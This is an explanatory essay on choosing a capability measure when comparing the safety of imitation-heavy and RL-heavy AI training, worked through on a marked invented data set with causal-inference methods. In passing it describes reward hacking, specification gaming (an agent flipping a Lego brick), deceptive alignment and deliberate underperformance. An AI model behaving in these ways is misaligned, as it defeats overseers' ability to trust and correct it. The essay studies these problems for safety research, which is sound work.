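# Choosing the Matching Variable for Capability-Matched Safety Comparisons Across AI Training Approaches

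## What capability matching is, and how the choice of variable can reverse a result

Capability matching is a way of comparing the safety of AI systems trained in different ways. A researcher takes systems that are about equally capable, one from each training approach, and compares how often each misbehaves. Medical researchers similarly compare smokers with non-smokers of the same age, because older people fall ill more often whether or not they smoke. Unlike age, capability has no agreed unit. Two systems can be trained with the same amount of computation and differ widely in what they can do, or score the same in exams and perform differently at work, so the researcher has to choose which measure to match on. That choice affects the size of the safety difference and sometimes which system appears safer.

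A *training approach* is a recognisable way of producing an AI system. Most of the debate compares imitation with reinforcement learning (RL). Imitation teaches a language model (a program that predicts text) to continue passages the way their human writers did. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. Developers now mix the two, so a realistic comparison is between an imitation-heavy approach and an RL-heavy one.

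The *safety outcome* is the measured behaviour being compared, such as the number of unsafe actions (for example, deleting a user's files without permission) per 100 test tasks. The *matching variable* is the quantity the researcher makes equal across systems before looking at the safety outcome. The four main candidates are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to produce a system), benchmark scores, task horizon (the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a system completes with a stated probability) and performance on paid work.

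Suppose a laboratory tests one system of each kind without matching them for capability, and finds that the RL-heavy one takes more unsafe actions. This is weak evidence about the training approaches, because they seldom produce equally capable systems, and developers often use reinforcement learning to get a more capable one. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a late-2024 post against using RL to make models more capable, agreed that RL raises capability faster and counted that against it, but denied that RL was worse for any theoretical reason beyond "it works better". An unmatched comparison cannot distinguish that position from the view that RL itself makes systems behave worse.

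Capability matters here because it changes both the chance of harm and the size of it. A weak system with access to a company's servers may never get far enough into a job to damage anything. A stronger one gets further and meets more occasions to do something it shouldn't, though it may also understand its instructions better and avoid accidents that the weak system would have caused, so the effect on the chance of harm could go either way. The size of the harm more plausibly goes one way: a system that loses the thread after ten minutes can do less damage than one that works unattended for a day. (A count of unsafe actions registers only the chance, which is a limit on the safety outcome however good the match is.)

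### The claim about a fixed level of capability

The idea of comparing systems at equal capability appeared in arguments before it was used in measurements. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) defended the publication of evaluation results by ARC Evals, a team he had helped to incubate. Part of his defence concerned language-model agents. An agent such as AutoGPT is a language model inside software that calls it repeatedly, breaks a job into steps and passes the result of each step to the next. A developer can therefore make a more capable system by training a larger language model or by building better agent software around an existing one. Christiano claimed that "at a fixed level of capability", a system is safer the more it relies on agent software and the less it relies on a larger model.

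Christiano gave several reasons. An agent like AutoGPT pursues its goal through individual steps that a human would rate highly, so the model's estimate of what people would accept affects every step. Developers don't have to specify a measurable target, which is where reward hacking starts (the system finds a way to score well without doing what its designer wanted). Better agent software also lets developers reach any given level of AI capability with weaker individual models. Christiano thought this made deceptive alignment less likely, because he tied its likelihood to the complexity of whatever training optimises end to end. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training for strategic reasons while holding other goals. Human-designed steps are also easier to follow and give overseers more places to intervene.

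Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, published a parallel argument in 2023. They illustrate the trouble with reward functions with an agent that was supposed to learn to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. They argue that designers would simply give a language agent the instruction in English. In 2021, Carlsmith had estimated the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence, at about 10% by multiplying four probabilities (0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents lower the 0.65 "moderately" and both 0.4s "very substantially". If that means halving the 0.65 and dividing each 0.4 by ten, the product falls to about 0.05%. If it means cutting the 0.65 by a quarter and each 0.4 by half,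 the product is about 1.9%. The estimate therefore varies nearly fortyfold depending on how one reads the two phrases.

The first of those probabilities already involves equal capability, since it is the probability that systems with an acceptably low chance of seeking power will prove much harder to build than systems that "perform similarly" without that property. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents in one place as more capable than rival architectures, but concede in another that language agents may struggle compared with RL agents on tasks that take know-how or experimentation. Both can be true, because which kind of agent is more capable depends on which tasks one counts. What it means for the two to perform similarly depends on that choice too.

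Replying to Christiano, a commenter, habryka, expected the fastest route to capable agents to be more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would produce systems that are hard to audit and align. On this view, the agency would come from training and sit inside the model, which need not have the readable steps Christiano was counting on. Christiano answered that he had meant knowledge useful for engineering better software around models, and he guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents work. That guess has held up poorly. By the end of 2024, as *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* noted, OpenAI had reported using reinforcement learning for its o1 model, and the debate had moved on to how such training affects safety.

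In the same exchange, Christiano also compared training approaches. He distinguished RL that rewards an action for its consequences from what he called process-based RL, in which an overseer judges the action itself, perhaps after reading a justification. He thought process-based RL was about as risky as imitation and probably more competitive, so he preferred small models trained with process-based RL to larger imitators. A commenter weakly disagreed, seeing no reason to think that scaling up an imitator was the more dangerous way to gain performance. Christiano said he would change his mind if he saw some indication that process-based RL raised the risk of deceptive alignment at a fixed level of capability, which is the kind of evidence a capability-matched comparison could provide.

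Another commenter accepted something like the fixed-level claim but pointed out that, even if the agent-based system is the safer of two equally capable systems, it doesn't follow that the next improvement to agent software is safer than the next improvement to the underlying model. Better software around an unchanged model makes the system more capable. The fixed-level claim compares only equally capable systems, so it doesn't establish whether the improved system is safer than the one before it. Christiano replied that a marginal move toward better agents and smaller models, with capability held fixed, would make the world safer. This seems right on his premises, but it mostly restates the claim. A developer who gets better agent software has no particular reason to shrink the model.

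Nobody in this exchange says how to measure the level. Christiano writes as if capability, a "given level of AI" and usefulness were one quantity, and his critics adopt the phrase. A year later, *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* (Leong, 2024) also doesn't specify a measure. The choice of measure matters because a developer who uses less RL but wants the same usefulness will probably need a smarter underlying model. If much of the danger comes from how smart the model is, matching on usefulness could favour the system with more RL.

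In the discussion under *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, one commenter's verdict on RL reverses depending on what is held equal. Given a particular text-generation model, the commenter would guess that adding RL increases the risk, and so rated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as riskier than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash. Given only a set of evaluation results for an unknown model, the same commenter would worry more if the model turned out to be a black box than if it had reached those results through RL and reasoning in readable text. These judgements are consistent, because matching on the base model counts the extra capability from RL against the RL system, while matching on results compares how easy two equally strong systems are to oversee.

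The commenter then described a matched pair as a thought experiment. A developer trains a large model and a small model on web text, then teaches both modular addition (6 + 2 mod 5 gives 3) from question-and-answer pairs. Only the large model learns it. The developer next asks the small model to write out its reasoning and rewards the whole chain of reasoning whenever the answer is right, until the small model does as well as the large one. The commenter preferred the small model because it could not do the sums until it reasoned in writing, so the writing probably reflects how it solves them. An overseer could check this by inserting plausible errors into the reasoning and seeing whether the answers get worse.

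The example makes a fair case for readable reasoning, but it is a weak capability match because the set-up makes the two models equal only at modular arithmetic. They also differ in size, in reward and in whether they reason in writing, so any of these could cause a safety difference. The writer of the original post made a similar point, arguing that models can reason in writing without open-ended RL and that systems built from simpler models in this way would be safer still. The writer also rejected the condition itself, arguing that the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of capability, and that only then does it make sense to ask which approach is safest at the chosen level.

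### Four matches on one set of numbers

A small invented data set illustrates how much the choice of matching variable can change the result. The P systems come from an imitation-heavy approach and the R systems from an RL-heavy one. Within each approach, training compute quadruples from one system to the next.

*Invented data*

| System | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Benchmark score | 50% horizon (hours) | Paid-task win rate (%) | Unsafe actions per 100 tasks |
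|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (imitation-heavy) | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 2.0 |
| P2 (imitation-heavy) | 4 | 60 | 1 | 30 | 3.0 |
| P3 (imitation-heavy) | 16 | 70 | 2 | 40 | 4.0 |
| R1 (RL-heavy) | 1 | 55 | 1 | 15 | 2.5 |
| R2 (RL-heavy) | 4 | 65 | 2 | 25 | 3.5 |
| R3 (RL-heavy) | 16 | 75 | 4 | 35 | 4.5 |

The 50% horizon is the length of task that the system completes half the time. The win rate is the share of paid jobs on which graders prefer the system's work to a professional's. The table presents each score as if it were the best the system could do on that test.

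Without matching, either approach can look safer, depending on which pair is compared. Testing R3 against P1 shows 2.5 more unsafe actions per 100 tasks under the RL-heavy approach (4.5 − 2.0), while testing R1 against P3 shows 1.5 fewer (2.5 − 4.0).

R2 is the system to match because it is the only R system within the P systems' range on every variable. R1's win rate is lower than any P system's, and R3's benchmark score and horizon are higher than any P system's. In each match, the researcher finds the point on the P ladder that equals R2 on the chosen variable, reads off the unsafe actions there, and subtracts that figure from R2's 3.5. A positive difference means the RL-heavy system is less safe.

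We first match on training compute. R2 and P2 each used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. R2 takes 3.5 unsafe actions per 100 tasks and P2 takes 3.0, a difference of +0.5, so the RL-heavy approach looks somewhat less safe.

R2 scores 65 on the benchmark, and no P system has that score. Since 65 is halfway between P2's 60 and P3's 70, linear interpolation gives a hypothetical P system with (3.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.5 unsafe actions. R2 also has 3.5, so the training approach appears to make no difference to safety when systems are matched on benchmark score.

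R2 also has an exact match on task horizon, but with a different system, P3. Both have a 50% horizon of 2 hours. P3 takes 4.0 unsafe actions, so the difference is 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5, and the RL-heavy system is now the safer of the two.

R2's win rate on paid work is 25%, halfway between P1's 20% and P2's 30%. Interpolating between P1 and P2 gives a P system with the same win rate that takes (2.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.5 unsafe actions. R2 takes 3.5, so the difference is 3.5 − 2.5 = +1.0, twice the gap at equal compute.

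R2's behaviour is the same in all four calculations, and only what it is compared with changes. The results are compatible because each calculation holds a different variable equal and so measures something different.

A little algebra gives the condition for a reversal. Each step up the P ladder adds 1.0 unsafe action per 100 tasks. Let *k* be the number of steps by which R2 stands above P2 on the matching variable: 0 for compute, 0.5 for benchmarks, 1 for horizon and −0.5 for paid work. The matched P system then takes 3.0 + *k* unsafe actions, and the difference is

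*D* = 3.5 − (3.0 + *k*) = 0.5 − *k*.

More generally, *D* = *d* − *s* × *k*, where *d* is the gap at equal compute and *s* is the number of unsafe actions that one more step of capability adds. A variable that rates the RL-heavy system highly pairs it with a more capable imitation-heavy system, which in this data set takes more unsafe actions, so the RL-heavy system looks better by comparison. The sign of *D* flips once *s* × *k* exceeds *d*, which here happens when the RL-heavy system's lead, *k*, is more than half a step. Benchmarks give it a lead of exactly half a step, so matching on them makes *D* zero.

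If capability had no effect on unsafe actions, *s* would be zero and all four variables would give +0.5. If more capable systems misbehaved less, *s* would be negative, and the variables that make the RL-heavy system look most capable would also make it look least safe. A researcher who knows roughly how the safety outcome changes with capability within one approach can therefore predict which way each variable will push the result before choosing one.

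## Deciding which question the comparison should answer

The four differences in the invented data (+0.5, 0, −0.5 and +1.0) estimate the answers to two questions. The first is how safety would change if a developer switched from the imitation-heavy approach to the RL-heavy one and kept the same resources. This change is the *total effect*, and it includes any effect of one approach producing a more capable system. The +0.5 at equal compute estimates it. The second question is whether the approaches would still differ in safety if their systems were equally capable. The other three numbers are competing estimates of this *difference at equal capability*, each based on a different measure of capability.

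Comparing smokers with non-smokers of the same age works because smoking doesn't change anyone's age, but training does change a model's capability. Statisticians call anything the treatment (here, the training approach) can affect a *post-treatment variable*, and they are wary of adjusting for one. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls such adjustment "almost always a bad idea". For a researcher who wants the total effect of the training approach, adjusting for capability removes part of that effect. A researcher who wants the difference at equal capability has to adjust for capability somehow, and runs into other problems.

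### Capability as a consequence of the approach

A causal graph for this comparison needs four boxes: the training approach, capability, the safety outcome and hidden causes. One arrow runs from the approach to capability and another from capability to the safety outcome, so the approach affects safety partly through capability. A third arrow runs directly from the approach to the safety outcome and covers its other effects on safety, such as teaching a system habits of gaming its score at any level of capability. Hidden causes, such as the quality of the training data and the care the team took, have arrows to both capability and the safety outcome. Training compute would be a fifth box, but researchers can often hold it equal because developers mostly set the compute budget before training starts.

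The total effect combines both routes from the approach to safety, which can have opposite effects. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's total effect on thrombosis could therefore be small even if its direct effect is harmful. An RL-heavy approach could likewise make systems more capable, and so more dangerous, while improving their behaviour at any given level of capability.

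The usual name for what remains when the intermediate variable stays fixed is the *controlled direct effect*, an idea that goes back to the statistician James Robins in 1986. In notation close to Pearl's, it is

CDE(*c*) = E[*Y*(RL-heavy, *c*)] − E[*Y*(imitation-heavy, *c*)],

where *Y*(*a*, *c*) is the number of unsafe actions per 100 tasks that a system would take if its developer used approach *a* and something set its capability to *c*. E stands for the average over the systems a developer might build.

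The phrase "something set its capability to *c*" is a problem because no one can set capability directly. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that the analyst must be able to describe a well-defined intervention on the intermediate variable. A developer who wants to bring P2 up to R2's level could train it with more compute, clean its data or put it inside better agent software, and each of these might affect safety differently. A researcher who matches R2 to a point higher on the P ladder has in effect chosen more compute.

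### Splitting the total effect in the running example

The earlier formula, *D* = *d* − *s* × *k*, splits the total effect, *d*, into a capability part, *s* × *k*, and the difference at equal capability, *D*. The table below gives R2's lead and the slope of the P ladder in each variable's units.

| Matching variable | R2's lead over P2 | Unsafe actions per unit | Capability part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
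| Benchmark score | 5 points | 0.1 per point | +0.5 | 0 |
| Task horizon | 1 doubling | 1.0 per doubling | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Paid-task win rate | −5 points | 0.1 per point | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Every row adds up to the total effect of +0.5. With capability measured by benchmarks, R2's extra capability accounts for all of it. With task horizon, R2's extra capability accounts for +1.0, and its better behaviour at a given horizon offsets this by 0.5. With paid work, R2 is less capable than P2, so we would expect it to take 0.5 fewer unsafe actions. It takes 0.5 more, so the remainder is +1.0.

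This arithmetic assumes that the relationship is linear, that the two approaches have parallel slopes, and that no hidden cause affects both capability and safety. A researcher with several systems on each ladder can check linearity, which means that unsafe actions rise by the same amount for each further point or doubling.

Whether the slopes are parallel matters more. Suppose that unsafe actions in the RL-heavy approach rose by 1.5 per doubling of task horizon, giving 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0 for R1, R2 and R3, while the P systems stayed as they are. R1 would take 1.0 fewer unsafe actions than P2 at a horizon of one hour, and R2 would take 0.5 fewer than P3 at two hours. No P system exists at four hours, but extending the P line to that horizon gives 5.0, the same as R3. The RL-heavy approach's advantage would shrink with every doubling and become a disadvantage beyond four hours, so there would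 be no single difference at equal capability to report. The split would also depend on which slope is applied to R2's extra doubling. The P slope gives +1.0 and −0.5, and the R slope gives +1.5 and −1.0.

For this reason, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* allows the subtraction only when the treatment and the intermediate variable don't interact and nothing confounds the intermediate variable with the outcome. The comparison of deaths in China and Italy in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* doesn't meet the first condition, because the question of which country is safer to catch the disease in has a separate answer for each age group. A safety comparison may similarly need a separate answer for each level of capability.

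The slopes of real systems are also uncertain. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports a correlation between capability and misalignment scores of −0.45 in its original 21 models, +0.07 in 19 models added later, and −0.16 in all 40. Within single organisations, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. A slope estimated from one set of systems could therefore have the wrong sign for another, which would also give the capability part the wrong sign.

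### How matching can add a bias of its own

If RL-heavy systems usually score higher than imitation-heavy ones at equal compute, an RL-heavy system that only ties was probably developed poorly in some way. Its developer may have used worse data or put in less effort, and either could also affect safety.

The bias can appear even when the approach has no effect on safety. Suppose that unsafe actions depend only on data quality, not on approach or capability. At some fixed level of compute, an imitation-heavy system with average data scores 60 and takes 3.0 unsafe actions per 100 tasks. Switching to the RL-heavy approach adds 5 points to the score, while poor data subtracts 5 points and adds 0.4 unsafe actions. An RL-heavy system therefore scores 65 with average data and 60 with poor data, so matching at 60 selects the system with poor data, which takes 3.4 unsafe actions. The matched comparison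 then attributes 0.4 extra unsafe actions per 100 tasks to the RL-heavy approach, although its true effect is zero.

Other hidden causes would push the result the opposite way. Some developers might cut back on safety training because it lowers benchmark scores by a few points, and their systems would then take more unsafe actions. The RL-heavy systems with scores low enough to match would tend to come from developers who hadn't cut back, so the RL-heavy approach would look safer than it is.

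Statisticians call this *collider bias* because, in a causal diagram, arrows from the treatment and from a hidden cause meet at the variable the researcher holds equal. A well-known case is the birthweight paradox. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts Yerushalmy's finding that among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked died less often than those whose mothers didn't, although smokers' babies died more often overall. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes VanderWeele's explanation. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is probably why the baby is small. If she didn't, the cause must be something else, possibly malnutrition or a birth defect, and that may be much more dangerous.

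Randomly assigning treatments doesn't protect a researcher who then conditions on something the treatment affected. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) demonstrated this with a survey experiment in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They showed 1,234 people a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a random group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her on the court by 0.214 on a four-point scale. But it appeared to raise support by 0.257 among people who placed themselves close to the judge ideologically, and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest. Reading about Trump had made people see the judge as more conservative. The people who then felt close to her were more conservative than those who felt close to her in the other group, so the researchers were no longer comparing similar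 people.

Montgomery and colleagues say that this kind of bias can be positive or negative and of any size. It isn't always large, though. Sperrin and colleagues derived equations for it in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, a paper on why obese patients with some diseases seem to live longer. They found that the bias was too small to explain the large paradoxical relationships in published studies, according to the review *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*.

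There is some evidence that hidden causes matter for AI systems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* adjusted safety rankings for capability and still found sizeable differences between organisations, with effect sizes of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Something about how an organisation works seems to affect safety without showing up in the capability score. This would bias a match only if it also affected capability. The audit doesn't establish whether it does, but data quality and effort are obvious candidates for causes that affect both.

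*Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) describes conditions under which the simple comparison is right. Its example is a trial of cosmetic surgery in which some patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. If the operation kills only through a rare reaction to the anaesthetic, and susceptibility to that reaction is unrelated to patients' general health or circumstances, the survivors in the two groups remain comparable.

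A similar problem arises in AI testing when researchers exclude runs that an agent failed to complete. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, excludes failed runs from its main safety rate, and models that are better at following instructions generally score higher on that rate. Excluding failed runs does little harm if they failed because of random software crashes. But if stronger agents complete hard tasks that weaker agents fail, the stronger agents' remaining runs include more hard tasks, and the two safety rates are measured on different mixes of tasks.

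### What statisticians offer instead

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) argues that standard methods of adjusting for post-treatment variables don't estimate causal effects. It proposes grouping cases by the values that the post-treatment variable would take under each treatment. To apply this here, a researcher would ask what each project, with its own team, data and budget, would have scored under each approach. Projects that would have scored 60 under both form one group. Comparing the approaches within that group gives a causal effect because the choice of approach doesn't affect which projects belong to it.

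But researchers seldom see both scores for a project, so they can't tell which projects belong in the group. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that such a group may be small or empty, which makes its use in decisions unclear. In the running example it is empty, because the two approaches give different capability at every level of compute, whether measured by benchmarks, task horizon or paid work.

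Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, is more permissive about adjustment in studies without random assignment, which include nearly all comparisons of commercial AI systems. He warns that adjusting and not adjusting can each produce bias, and describes two situations in which adjusting may be advisable. In the first, the post-treatment variable is a plausible stand-in for something important that no one measured beforehand, as when pupils' test scores in their second year of high school stand in for their scores before high school. A test of general knowledge might similarly stand in for a developer's undisclosed training data, provided RL does little to raise scores on it. In the second, the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment shouldn't have changed much. If RL-heavy systems knew far more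 Portuguese than imitation-heavy ones, for example, the likely reason would be different training text. In both situations, Rosenbaum expects the researcher to check how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about how the treatment affects the variable.

A cleaner solution is to control how the systems become equally capable. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state Rosenbaum's general point as a condition: comparing cases at the same observed value of an intermediate variable isn't causal unless that value is essentially random, given the treatment and the background variables. A laboratory could come close to this with small models by using the same data and team for both approaches and changing only the compute. The guide *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that such effects can, in principle, be studied by experiment. For systems already on the market, researchers have to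 rely on what developers disclose. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, offer a way to estimate the controlled direct effect from such data and check how sensitive the estimate is to hidden causes.

### The objection to holding capability equal at all

Better statistics wouldn't resolve the concern in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, which gives first priority to staying below a dangerous level of capability. If the main danger of RL is that it makes systems too capable, matching on capability removes the effect that matters most. In the running example, a researcher who matches on task horizon would report that the RL-heavy approach is safer by 0.5, but a developer who switched to it on the same budget would release an agent with twice the horizon and more unsafe actions.

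The commenter on the other side replied that economic and political incentives will keep capability research going, so the open question is how developers reach a given level of capability. Another commenter put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at about zero. The writer agreed that stopping open-ended RL (RL meant to raise capability by rewarding solved problems) would be very hard, but wanted to work out the consequences of each path before deciding what to advocate. The first commenter also proposed softening the priority so that a developer could exceed a dangerous level if its safety features were strong enough to match, but the writer didn't accept that.

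Much of this disagreement depends on what a developer without RL would do. It might stop at a lower level of capability, or it might spend more to reach the same one. Let *f* be the share of the RL-heavy system's lead that the imitation-heavy developer would make up by other means. On task horizon, the safety difference between the systems they would actually release is

0.5 − 1.0 × *f*.

This is the total effect when *f* is 0 and the difference at equal capability, −0.5, when *f* is 1. The RL-heavy approach comes out safer if the other developer would close more than half the gap.

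Neither side in the thread estimates anything like *f*, and it probably varies. When customers want an agent for two-hour jobs and have no use for a better one, both approaches will tend to produce two-hour agents, and the commenter's reply is a good one. The reply is weaker for developers competing to have the most capable system, because they have no fixed level to aim for. A developer who finds a cheaper way to reach two hours will probably spend the savings on reaching four.

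### Which decision needs which number

A developer with a fixed training budget needs the total effect. It will release whatever the budget produces, so any harm that comes through higher capability counts. In the running example, the figure to use is +0.5. The developer should hold all its resources equal, including compute, data and staff time, because an approach can use little compute but a lot of human labour.

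A buyer who needs a job done should compare systems that can do that job. If the job takes two hours and both systems complete it equally often, the choice is between R2 and P3, and R2 takes 0.5 fewer unsafe actions. The buyer can also ignore most hidden causes. If an RL-heavy system misbehaves, that is a reason not to buy it, even if the cause was the developer's poor data rather than RL.

A regulator setting a capability threshold needs to know the difference between approaches at that threshold, when they are matched on the variable the rule uses. A rule that applies from a two-hour horizon treats R2 and P3 alike, though P3 takes 0.5 more unsafe actions than R2. A rule that applies from 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP treats R2 and P2 alike, though R2 takes 0.5 more than P2. If the threshold works as a ceiling, developers using either approach would tend to build up to the same level and stop, which weakens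 the objection to conditioning on capability.

A funder choosing which approach to support has the hardest problem. It needs both quantities and a guess at *f*, because its money may change how capable developers make their systems as well as which approach they use. It also needs the causal version of the difference at equal capability, because it is paying for systems that don't exist yet, which may not share the hidden faults of the systems in the sample. Pearl gives a medical example in which different decisions also need different effects. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The total effect shows how much good the drug does if patients keep taking aspirin as they do now. Deciding whether to encourage aspirin requires knowing the drug's direct effect both with and without aspirin.

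### Five tests for a matching variable

A researcher has to equalise resources to estimate the total effect, but choose a measure of capability to estimate the difference at equal capability. The causal graph suggests five tests for that measure.

The matching variable should reflect how the harm would occur. Suppose the harm comes from long unattended work, but the researcher matches on benchmark scores. R2's imitation-heavy counterpart, at 65 points, lies halfway between P2 and P3, which puts its horizon at about 1.4 hours. R2's horizon is 2 hours, half a doubling longer, which adds 0.5 unsafe actions. The benchmark match shows no difference only because these extra unsafe actions cancel out R2's better behaviour at a given horizon.

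A given score should also represent the same level of ability under both approaches. If RL training included practice on problems much like those in the benchmark, 3 of R2's 65 points might come from that practice rather than broader ability. R2's proper counterpart would then score 62 and take 3.2 unsafe actions, and the difference would be +0.3 instead of zero.

Next, the variable should be free of *criterion contamination*, which occurs when the capability score and the safety outcome partly record the same behaviour. For example, a horizon test might fail any run in which the agent deletes a file without permission, so that unsafe actions lower the capability score. If this cut R2's measured horizon from 2 hours to 1.4, the researcher would pair it with a weaker imitation-heavy system that takes 3.5 unsafe actions, and R2's advantage of 0.5 would disappear. Cheating that a test counts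 as success raises the score instead.

The two scores can correlate without contamination. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and training compute, while measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weaponisation risk correlate negatively with capability. Some of these correlations may exist because capability changes behaviour, which is part of what a researcher wants to measure. To find contamination, the researcher has to read the scoring rules and check whether one action can change both scores.

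The fourth requirement is equal elicitation. *Elicitation* is everything a tester does, at test time or by light further training, to get a system to show what it can do. If one system gets better tools or more attempts, its score rises while its underlying capability stays the same, and it is matched with a more capable system than it should be. A matching variable is easier to use if testers can give both systems comparable help and show that they did.

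Finally, the comparison needs *overlap*, a range of the matching variable in which both approaches have systems. Piccininni and Stensrud similarly need each group in their surgery trial to contain some survivors. In the running example, the approaches overlap from 55 to 70 points on the benchmark and from 20% to 35% on paid work, but on task horizon they overlap for only one doubling, from one hour to two. R3, with a horizon of four hours, has no imitation-heavy counterpart. A researcher can extend the P line to four hours, but the result then depends on how imitation-heavy systems would behave at a horizon none of them has reached.

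## Matching on training compute

Training compute measures the resources a developer used, while the other three matching variables measure what the system can do. Matching on compute therefore estimates the total effect. In the running example, the overlap is complete because every P system has an R system that used the same amount of compute. All three pairs show a difference of +0.5 (2.5 − 2.0, 3.5 − 3.0 and 4.5 − 4.0).

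The main attraction of compute is that its value is fixed before anyone tests the system. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that developers can estimate compute before training and know it before deployment. Outsiders such as cloud providers could check it without seeing trade secrets. A model that deletes files, cheats on a benchmark or underperforms on purpose still took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the matching variable is free of criterion contamination and doesn't depend on elicitation.

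### Counting the operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2*N* operations per token to make a prediction. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about 4*N* more operations per token. Training on *T* tokens therefore takes about 6*NT* operations, and generating *T* tokens takes about 2*NT*. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number of active parameters.

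The European Commission (2025) gives the 6*NT* rule as an approximation for large models in its guidelines on applying the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. One example model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

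In the running example, each fourfold increase in compute adds 1.0 unsafe action per 100 tasks on the P ladder, so miscounting one system's compute by a factor of *r* moves the result by log₄ *r*. A factor of 1.4 moves it by 0.24, about half the difference the researcher is trying to measure.

### What to count for each approach

The 6*NT* rule suits imitation of human text because the text already exists, so nearly all the compute goes into learning from it. In RL, the model first has to generate its own attempts. If it makes one attempt at each task and trains on it, each token takes 2*N* FLOPs to generate and 6*N* to learn from. If it makes ten attempts and trains only on the best one, each token it learns from takes 10 × 2*N* + 6*N* = 26*N* FLOPs, more than four times as many as a token of human text.

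AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a single move during training took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and learning from it took about 10¹¹. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Imitation can have a similar hidden cost when another model writes the text. Take a student model with 10 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 100 billion active parameters:

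- Training the student costs 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Writing the text costs 2 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The total is 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.3 times the compute used to train the student alone. If the teacher was trained on 10 trillion tokens, that used another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and including it brings the total to 54 times the student-only figure.

Regulators and their advisers have had to decide which of these costs to include:

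| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Private text written by a teacher | Counts, even if discarded | Doesn't count |
| Public text written by a teacher | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training the teacher | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
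| Inherited weights | Counts | Counts only the largest inherited model |

The Commission's rule for private synthetic data appears to cover RL attempts too, and Erben and colleagues explicitly count self-play. Under the Commission's rule, the compute of the student above is 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the developer keeps the teacher's text private and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the text is publicly available, although the student is the same either way. The rule leaves out the compute used to generate public text because nobody can reliably distinguish public synthetic text from other public text.

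This choice alone can reverse a safety comparison. Suppose R2's figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP left out the compute for text from a teacher, and the full figure is 4.3 times higher. R2's match on the P ladder is then just above P3, at about 4.1 unsafe actions, and the difference changes from +0.5 to −0.6.

The regulatory rules are meant to flag models that are likely to be highly capable, not to compare training approaches. A researcher estimating the total effect should count all the compute the developer would need after switching approach. The RL-heavy system's total should therefore include the compute used to train a reward model (a model that scores the attempts), because the developer wouldn't need one for imitation. The researcher can leave out the compute used to train a teacher if the teacher would exist anyway.

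Inherited weights cause a different problem. RL usually starts from a model that has already learned by imitation. Comparing that model before and after RL doesn't match compute, because the later version has used more. Erben and colleagues report that RL and other post-training (training after the initial imitation phase) took about 20% of the compute for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A system that began as P2 and had the same split would have used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its proper match is an imitation-heavy system that used the extra 10²⁵ FLOP for more imitation.

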